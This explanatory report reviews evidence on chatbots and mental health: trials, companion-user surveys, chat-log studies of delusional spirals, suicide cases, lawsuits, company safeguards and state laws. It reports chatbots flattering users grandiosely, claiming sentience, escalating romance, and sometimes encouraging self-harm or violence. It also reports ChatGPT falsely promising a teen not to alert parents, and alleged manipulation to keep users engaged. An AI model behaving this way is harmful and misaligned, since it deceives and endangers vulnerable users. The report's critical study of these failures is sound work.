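The trials are also too small to rule out rare harms. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that the Therabot team noted no adverse events. But when none occur among 106 people, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, by the usual 95% standard. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have a 90% chance of including no such case, and a trial with 983 users would have a 37% chance.

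Harm could also go unrecorded when people drop out. Someone who feels worse after talking to a chatbot may stop using it and ignore the final survey. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, the people who stayed tended to have liked AI more from the start than those who dropped out.

### When the alternative is no care

Many people who need mental health treatment are waiting for it, which gives defenders of these trials a good answer to the complaint that a waiting list is too easy to beat. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries, and that waits for mental health services average more than three months. Mexico has about one psychiatrist for every 100,000 people. Jacobson told Dartmouth that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Almost three-quarters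 of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment when they joined.

For these people, whether a chatbot is better than what they have now is a more urgent question than whether it is as good as a therapist, and comparing it with no treatment tests that directly. Mindsurf's maker charges institutions about a dollar per user per month, so even a modest benefit could justify the price in a country with so few psychiatrists.

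The argument is strongest for supervised therapy chatbots and for people with mild to moderate symptoms, because most of the evidence comes from them. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT. Kuta and colleagues found that, over three weeks, people who used ChatGPT did better on one measure of depression than people who had no treatment, but the comparison was exploratory and only 60 people had used ChatGPT.

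The alternative to a therapy chatbot is also changing. Kuta and colleagues had to tell their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological help during the trial. Outside a trial, someone waiting for a therapist can open ChatGPT immediately, so a new therapy chatbot increasingly needs to be better than ChatGPT as well as no treatment.

Suicidal people may face the same three-month wait, and whether a chatbot helps matters most for them. They may still be able to use a hotline or an emergency department, so a waiting list is not their only alternative. Until researchers can safely include them in trials and measure suicidal thoughts directly, an average improvement in other people's depression is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for them.

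## Following companion and heavy users over time

Most people in the trials used a chatbot for only a few minutes a day, often because researchers had asked them to. People who talk to an AI companion every night choose to do so, and researchers can hardly assign people at random to do that for a year. Researchers can instead survey these users and read the conversations they share, and a few studies have followed up with them months later.

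### Companion users on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories, and the researchers used language models to help sort the 4,664 sessions.

Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51.0% described their relationship with the character they used most in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and people sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of the donated sessions. A company that only asked users why they use its chatbot would miss many who confide in it.

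The 80.3% may overstate how many were confiding, because much of the activity on Character.AI is role-play. The supplement to the published version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), gives examples of what counted as support. In one, a user asks "a wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds more like a fantasy story than a plea for help. Participants also chose which conversations to donate, and donors had lower well-being and were more willing to disclose than other participants.

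The researchers measured well-being with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. At the same intensity of use, people who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than other users. Some of this gap may come from the survey itself, because three of the six statements concern relationships, and people who seek company because they lack it will score low whatever the chatbot does.

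Across the sample, people who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being, although the measure of intensity included feelings such as pride in using chatbots as well as time spent. Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, intensity had almost no link with well-being.

People with few relatives or friends to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the research, says that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small social networks. But in the paper's figures, intense use was associated with higher well-being on average, and more strongly among people with few close contacts. Still, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot's companionship made up for a lack of close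 contacts.

### When disclosure goes with feeling worse

People who confide in others usually have closer relationships and better well-being. If the same were true of people who confide in chatbots, a chatbot's readiness to discuss any subject would be some evidence that it is good for them.

Among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, each standard deviation increase in willingness to disclose was associated with well-being about 0.30 points lower. Among other users, it was associated with well-being 0.08 points higher.

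One explanation is that the chatbot fails the person who confides in it. The Stanford researchers suggest that chatbots may respond badly to emotional messages, cannot share personal experiences in return, and come from companies that want the conversation to continue. If a woman tells a character on an app about her childhood, it can reply with as much sympathy as a friend would, but she is no less alone afterwards. A friend might also talk about their own childhood and call her the next day.

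The other explanation is that people who feel worse have more to disclose. In the donated chats with the most personal disclosures, 60.8% of the content concerned emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". That user's unhappiness began long before Character.AI existed. Similarly, patients who tell their doctor the most about pain are probably in more pain than others, but that doesn't mean the doctor caused it.

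Both explanations could be true, and a single survey cannot separate them. The result is also fragile. It depends on about 133 people who chose companionship from a list, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions. They also asked how willing people were to disclose, which may differ from how much they actually disclosed. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat someone's openness with a chatbot as a sign that the chatbot is helping.

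### The same questions a year later

In a follow-up study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the same research group surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Both surveys covered well-being, intensity of use, companionship and willingness to disclose. The second also asked how much time people had spent with others in person each day over the past week.

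People who used chatbots intensely at the start later used them more for companionship and were more willing to disclose. But greater willingness to disclose at the start did not predict heavier use a year later. About a quarter of those who returned for the follow-up had stopped using chatbots.

The researchers propose that companions harm well-being by taking the place of human contact. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The size of this path is the product of its two steps. One standard deviation more intensity went with 0.17 SD less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being:

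−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is about a tenth of what researchers commonly call a small effect. The paper's summary attributes the link between chatbot use and well-being mainly to reduced human contact, but the figures don't clearly support this. After the researchers accounted for time spent with people, a link of −0.06 remained, which was not statistically significant but was larger than the part explained by reduced human contact.

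#### What two surveys can establish

Because the researchers knew how people felt at the start, they could check whether early chatbot use predicted well-being a year later. They found only an indirect link, through chatbot use at the time of the second survey, when they also measured human contact and well-being.

The order of events within that second survey is therefore unknown. If a man lost his job in the eleventh month, stopped seeing his colleagues and then turned to a companion, his answers would still fit the proposed path. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that, in general, measuring everything at once cannot show that the supposed middle step came before the outcome.

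Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by blending the first and second measurements to simulate use at points between the surveys. The link between use and well-being stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave the first measurement more weight. The blend also adds no new information about the months between the surveys.

Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intense use than those who did not. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first average includes many happier people who never came back, so the difference overstates how much people's lives got worse. The researchers adjusted only for the differences they had measured.

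### Loneliness as cause and effect

More frequent surveys give a better idea of whether chatbot use or loneliness comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they surveyed participants four times, which let them compare changes in chatbot use with how people felt four months later.

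Folk and Dunn found that when people turned to chatbots for company more than before, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated later, and that people who felt isolated went on to use chatbots more. This two-way pattern appeared only on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling more disconnected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

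*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a smaller study, surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a stricter analysis designed to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, but it did not produce a usable result.

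Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. She also told the Association for Psychological Science that nobody knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Talking to a chatbot does not always replace talking to people. In another of her studies, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

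### Emotional use of ChatGPT

General-purpose chatbots have many more users than companion apps, but most of their conversations aren't about companionship. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and MIT searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. They used software to label the conversations so that nobody had to read them. They also collected 4,076 survey responses and tracked about 6,000 especially heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months.

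Even among these heavy users, most showed each sign rarely or never. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use stayed level or fell for most people and rose for a minority.

Phang and colleagues saw in OpenAI's data that some people's emotional use of ChatGPT was growing, but they could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in those people's lives had caused the growth. The conversations date from late 2024, when voice mode was still in its early versions.

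Comparing people who chose voice with people who chose text can mislead. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common by voice as by text. At least part of that difference probably came from who chose to speak and what they wanted to talk about, rather than from voice itself. When a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI assigned people to voice or text at random, ChatGPT's own replies showed such signs more often in text.

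### Groups of users who differ

Some studies find that people with close ties to a chatbot are less lonely than others. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who used AI for social purposes, three-quarters of whom used general-purpose chatbots. They sorted people into five groups by how close, useful and humanlike the AI seemed to them. The table shows each group's average scores, on a scale of 1 to 7, for loneliness and for how much closeness and care they felt from the AI.

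| Group | Share of users | Loneliness | Closeness and care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bond | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Casual bond | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Treats AI as an object | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The people with the strongest bonds were the least lonely, but there were only about 30 of them. Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in closeness and care but only 4% in loneliness. The first figure is unsurprising, because people who feel close to an AI will say so. The second suggests that how someone relates to a chatbot is a poor guide to how lonely they are.

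The evidence for a benefit looks stronger among older people. Chen, Yang and Chang surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company (*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, 2026). The users were less lonely than the non-users, and the gap was more than twice as large among people with weak social ties as among those with strong ones. Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier.

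The studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this seems to contradict the findings from Character.AI. Chen and colleagues compared users with people who did not use AI for company, while everyone in the Stanford studies already used Character.AI. A widow who chats to an AI in the evening may be better off than a neighbour who has nobody to talk to, but worse off than a student who uses the same app to write stories. The Guangzhou survey also took place only once, so its result may reflect that sociable people were more likely to hear about AI companions from their families.

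A third survey, also from China, found the reverse pattern. Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, divided 1,090 people into five groups, and the 378 who relied on AI most for emotional support and company had the lowest well-being. They also reported the least support from other people and the least need for it, so some of the difference may come from how people used the rating scales. The researchers did not test whether AI use and well-being were related.

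### What observation can settle

Observational studies are good at showing who uses companion chatbots and how. They have ruled out some claims, such as that only people who want a companion end up with one, or that heavy users are always unhappy. They can also follow people over years of use, which no trial has done.

Studies that follow companion and heavy users over time cannot show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot. Monthly surveys would help establish the order of events, but that order can mislead. Someone might start talking to a companion in March because of the first signs of a depression that only becomes obvious in April.

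Sudden changes to a product could provide better evidence. Wang-Sun and colleagues describe how OpenAI upset many users in August 2025 when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The company made the change on the same day regardless of how users were doing, so a before-and-after comparison with people who did not use ChatGPT would be less biased by who chooses to use a companion. The comparison would still mix the shock of losing a familiar chatbot with any effect of having had one.

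A company does not need to know whether its companion chatbot makes people unwell before it protects them. If the users who confide in it most are more likely to be unwell, they need more careful replies and a way to reach human help, even if they were unwell before they started using it.

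## Cases of harm: chat logs, patient records and lawsuits

Averages over hundreds of users can hide a few who are seriously harmed. Chat logs, patient records and court filings provide much more detail about these people than surveys do, but most of these cases become known because something has already gone wrong.

### Chat logs from 19 people

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Some sent in their logs through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, and they had no logs from people who used chatbots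 just as heavily without harm.

Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One person began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Another tried to found a church. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

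The researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as claiming to have feelings or expressing a wish to die. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked every message against every code. On a sample of 560 messages, its answers matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. Two researchers also read every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

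#### Flattery, sentience and affection

Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, although the average across participants, shown in a chart, is just over 70%. Their broad definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of messages and which counsellors also do to show that they are listening. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages described the user or their ideas as having grand significance. One chatbot compared a user's idea to inventions worth billions of dollars.

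The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Shortly after a user expressed romantic interest, they were 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience and 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest themselves.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a romantic message from the user or the chatbot as after other messages at a similar point. They continued for over 50% longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely both to declare love and to stay, so the pattern doesn't show that affection made the conversations longer. The logs fit the mathematical account of delusional spirals, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other, but don't show which of them drives the process.

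#### Replies to people in crisis

When users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm, the chatbots acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. They encouraged it in a third of cases according to the paper's chart, but in 17% according to its text.

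Acknowledging pain is part of a good response, and Moore and colleagues point out that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients. But in these logs chatbots showed sympathy more often than they tried to keep the person safe, so they sometimes sympathized without trying to protect the person.

These rates describe people the researchers selected because harm had occurred, so the rates cannot show how chatbots treat suicidal users in general. They also cannot show that sycophancy caused the harm, because chatbots might flatter heavy users just as often in conversations that end well.

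### Psychiatric records

Psychiatric records can include patients who have not blamed a chatbot or volunteered for a study. Olsen and colleagues at Aarhus University searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region, according to PsyPost. They looked for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 181 mentions, Futurism reports. After reading the notes, they identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems.

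Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about one in 1,400, but that figure doesn't measure how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. The records began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and nobody knows how many of the patients ever used a chatbot. Staff could record chatbot use only if the subject came up. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, told Healthcare in Europe that the study had found only "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks mentions of harm rose over time partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots.

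The count from the notes may also include some patients whom chatbots did not harm. A man in a manic episode may talk to ChatGPT all night because he is already ill, and his doctor may record the conversations as contributing to his illness. Østergaard still considers the evidence strong enough to advise caution for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. They could be harmed if that advice were delayed until the evidence was certain.

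#### A patient in California

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman whose doctors could read her chat logs as well as examine her. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After several nearly sleepless days of heavy chatbot use, she became convinced that he had left behind a digital version of himself. Live Science reports that the chatbot's replies grew more supportive of this belief over one night. Doctors treated her in hospital with antipsychotic medication, and the delusion went away.

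UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* reports that she had never had psychosis before but had several risk factors. Three months later she became psychotic again. By then she had stopped taking the antipsychotic, gone back to prescription stimulants and continued her heavy chatbot use, so it is unclear which of these contributed to the relapse. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in her treatment, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

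Other cases have the same difficulty. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a patient who had AI-related delusions and a drug-induced psychosis at the same time. Joseph Pierre told PBS that chatbots seem to contribute to psychosis in some people with no significant history of it, but that they probably worsen existing illness much more often. If he is right, people who were already vulnerable are at greatest risk.

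### Three deaths

#### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and depressed, but neither they nor her best friend nor her therapist knew that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend looked through Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been acting as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared the log with NPR for *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

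The log shows that she confided in ChatGPT and that it recommended the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she contacted it. Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. This is plausible, but Rottenberg might have hidden her thoughts from everyone even if ChatGPT had not existed. Her parents chose not to sue.

OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect warning signs and to encourage people to contact someone they trust. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, thinks suggestions are not enough for someone who intends to die. She said such a person needs to be connected to a human who can assess the risk and get them into care. Rottenberg had a therapist who could have done this, but she confided in ChatGPT instead.

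#### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

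OpenAI denied in a court filing that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act, according to Metz.

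These are the two sides' arguments, not a court's findings, and both could be partly true. He may have been at serious risk before he opened ChatGPT, and ChatGPT may still have made things worse. If OpenAI's count is right, it helps the company's defence, but it also means that a chatbot can repeatedly refer someone to help without getting them to safety.

#### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been struggling with his mental health and had exchanged sexualised messages with a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. She and families in similar cases accused it of negligence, deceptive practices and wrongful death.

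In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave both sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The settlement doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to the teenager's death, because a company may settle either because it expects to lose or to avoid a painful public trial.

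### The lawsuits since then

OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits. In February 2026 a California court brought many of them together in San Francisco (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Superior Court of California, 2026). Some of the suits concern violence against others. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and separate state and federal cases concern whether ChatGPT contributed to each death. In April a federal judge refused to pause the case about Soelberg's death (Daily Journal, 2026).

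States have also sued chatbot companies. Kentucky became the first to do so when it sued Character.AI early in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits against OpenAI. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that a harmful product was safe, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

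Eight U.S. states suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They say its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion are ways to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

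OpenAI replied that its protections for young people are "industry-leading", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The company wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenage users spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures describe typical use, so they provide little information about a teenager who spends hours a night describing a wish to die.

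The Associated Press points out that the alleged incidents may all have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous, although tests generally show that newer models reply more safely to people in distress.

Because the states are suing under consumer protection laws, a court could decide that OpenAI misled the public without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular death. The private cases address causation more directly. Both kinds of case may force OpenAI to hand over internal records, which could be better evidence than individual stories of how often its safeguards fail.

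### What individual cases can establish

A single authentic chat log can prove that a chatbot is capable of a particular failure. It can also show whether a dangerous idea came from the user or the chatbot, how the replies changed over weeks, and whether anyone outside the conversation knew what was happening. Testers can then look for the same pattern in other models.

Individual cases cannot show how common such failures are. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Among a billion people, the worldwide suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year would mean about 90,000 deaths a year, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of the people who died would have confided in ChatGPT, and some of their logs would contain bad replies.

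If ChatGPT raised or lowered that risk by 1%, about 900 more or fewer people would die each year. Reading individual logs would not show which effect it had.

A case also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Rottenberg might have confided in her therapist or in nobody. Even a log with an appalling reply doesn't settle this, though it may show that the company should have prevented the reply.

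The same limits apply when people credit a chatbot with keeping them alive. In a 2024 survey by Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. In the Mental Health UK poll, a fifth of users said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. These people may well be right, since a chatbot may have helped them through a terrible night when they had nobody else to talk to.

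But suicidal crises often pass, so some of these people would have survived anyway. Surveys cannot include anyone who died, and people who recovered quietly have no reason to sue, so neither source covers the full range of outcomes. It would be inconsistent to accept either the deaths or the survivors' accounts as proof of chatbots' effects while dismissing the other as anecdotes.

### What companies changed

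OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raine family sued, and introduced them in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about some dangerous conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would begin estimating users' ages from their behaviour. That year it also added alerts about eating disorders, reminders to take a break, and rules against ChatGPT using romantic language or claiming to have feelings (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

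Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts from accounts that mostly posed as teenagers. It sent about half the prompts before the August launch and half after it. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts warranted referring the user for help. The table shows how ChatGPT's replies to those prompts changed.

| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
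|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| At least one question | Nearly all | 13% |

ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to an adult, which might have helped in a case like Rottenberg's. But it almost stopped asking questions, such as whether the person was in immediate danger. The clinicians thought much of what it wrote was sound, and it firmly refused sexual role-play. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the new teen settings may not explain every difference. Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

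#### Alerts and age checks

Testers also set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. In conversations of up to an hour, the testers disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of these accounts had been linked for longer. In the weeks of wider testing, parents received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious disclosure.

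An alert system that warns parents too late, or not at all, could be worse than none if they rely on it. More sensitive alerts would also have drawbacks. In the study of 19 users, more than a third of the messages that the software flagged as violent were not. A teenager whose parents receive a false alarm may stop confiding in anyone. One of the teenagers the testers invented lived with an abusive father, and alerting such a father could put a real child in danger.

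Chatbots should also be honest with teenagers about parental alerts. In one test, ChatGPT told a user posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, even though the alerts were switched on. Some teenagers would say less if they knew about the alerts, but it is hard to justify gaining their trust with a false promise.

OpenAI's age checks failed in the tests. Testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, writing about puberty, homework and middle school. Some said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The system may need more than a week to work, but a child in crisis may come to harm before then.

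Even a perfect age check would not protect vulnerable adults. Rottenberg was 29, so a parental alert would not have reached her family. Common Sense Media noted at the launch that OpenAI had not disclosed how many families had linked their accounts. The experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* agreed that ChatGPT for Teens needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it.

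#### Keeping minors out

Character.AI went further and, in late 2025, stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban removes the main danger for users the company correctly identifies as minors, but it doesn't show what they do instead. Some may talk to friends more, while others may lie about their age or move to a less careful app. A study would have to follow the same teenagers across apps to find out.

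OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues against a general ban, which the company compares to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until adulthood. The comparison is fair for homework but less convincing for long conversations about suicide, which a company could restrict without taking away the rest of the product.

### New laws

Several American states have passed laws that deal directly with companion chatbots or AI therapy. The table covers three of them.

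| Law | In force since | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's law on AI therapy (HB 1806) | August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists may use AI for administration and some support, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Companies must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must regularly remind users that the companion is not human. |
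| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Companies must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and disclose that a companion is AI if users could be misled. Known minors must get break reminders every three hours and protection from sexual content. |

It is too early to tell whether these laws reduce harm, since none of the three was in force before August 2025. Evidence about the measures they require is mixed.

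Crisis referrals are sensible, but they did not prevent harm to Rottenberg, who received one, or to Raine, who by OpenAI's account received more than 100. Varadarajan and colleagues found no clear link between receiving a referral and contacting a professional.

Reminders that a chatbot is not human may help a child who is confused about this. They would do less for people like the 19 whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, many of whom knew they were talking to an AI and believed it was conscious. A rule against chatbots claiming to be sentient, like the one OpenAI adopted for teenagers, addresses that belief more directly. Moore and colleagues recommend such a rule for all users of general-purpose chatbots, along with a ban on chatbots expressing romantic or platonic attachment.

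Break reminders every three hours would never reach the average teenager, who spends less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. They could reach people in very long conversations, provided the company counts total time. Common Sense Media's testers saw no reminder during three-hour sessions split across several chats.

Illinois's law protects people from untested products that claim to treat them. But it may also restrict some of the better-tested products, because the strongest evidence of benefit comes from trials of therapy chatbots with human monitoring. The law may also leave the most widely used chatbots unrestricted, since people in Illinois can still confide in general-purpose ones that aren't marketed as therapy.

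From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their companion chatbots made, but the state will need other evidence to find out how many people got help.

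## Learning and self-education on subjects people avoid

Many embarrassing questions have nothing to do with a crisis. Suppose a 22-year-old woman finds sex painful. She has told nobody, and she doesn't know whether she is ill, inexperienced or unlucky. A chatbot tells her that pain during sex is common, has several treatable causes and is a good reason to see a doctor. She doesn't understand the part about pelvic floor muscles, so she asks twice for a simpler explanation. She then asks how to bring up the pain at an appointment, and the chatbot helps her write two sentences to read out.

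She can ask a chatbot to explain something as often as she needs without embarrassing herself in front of another person, and she learns words she didn't have before. A leaflet could have given her the facts, but it couldn't have explained them a second or third time. A good nurse could have done both, but only after she had found the courage to ask. The man who has been finding blood in the toilet could benefit in the same way. Once he knows that doctors ask about "a change in bowel habit", he can start with that phrase, which is easier to say than his own words.

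The chatbot has to do fairly little to give this kind of help. It doesn't have to judge the woman's state of mind or support her for months, and if it gets a detail wrong, the doctor has a chance to correct it.

### Learning about a subject and being counselled through it

The same subject can lead to two very different requests.

| Subject | A question about the subject | A request for counselling |
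|---|---|---|
| Sex | What can make sex painful? | Sex hurts, and my boyfriend says I'm making it up. Should I just put up with it? |
| Drinking | What happens to the body when a heavy drinker stops? | I stopped yesterday and I can't stop shaking. Can you get me through tonight? |
| Debt | What happens to someone's debts when they die? | I owe more than I'll ever earn and my wife doesn't know. What do I do now? |
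| Abuse | What counts as controlling behaviour? | He's been reading my messages again. Should I leave tonight? |

Questions in the middle column have much the same good answer for everyone, and the reader can compare a chatbot's answer with a textbook or a health service's website. For questions in the right column, a good answer depends on who is asking, what they have left out and what happens over the next few hours. The drinker could get a perfect explanation of withdrawal from a chatbot and would still need medical help that night, because severe alcohol withdrawal can kill.

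Research often blurs the distinction between educational and "quasi-clinical" uses of chatbots. *Artificial intelligence in college students' mental health education* counts strengthening students' ability to manage themselves as educational, and help with symptoms as quasi-clinical. Much of the research it reviewed concerned self-help for symptoms, not education in the strict sense. Users also blur the distinction. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that people can move from a practical question to an emotional one in the same chat window, without ever deciding to look for a mental health service.

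### What people learn from chatbots

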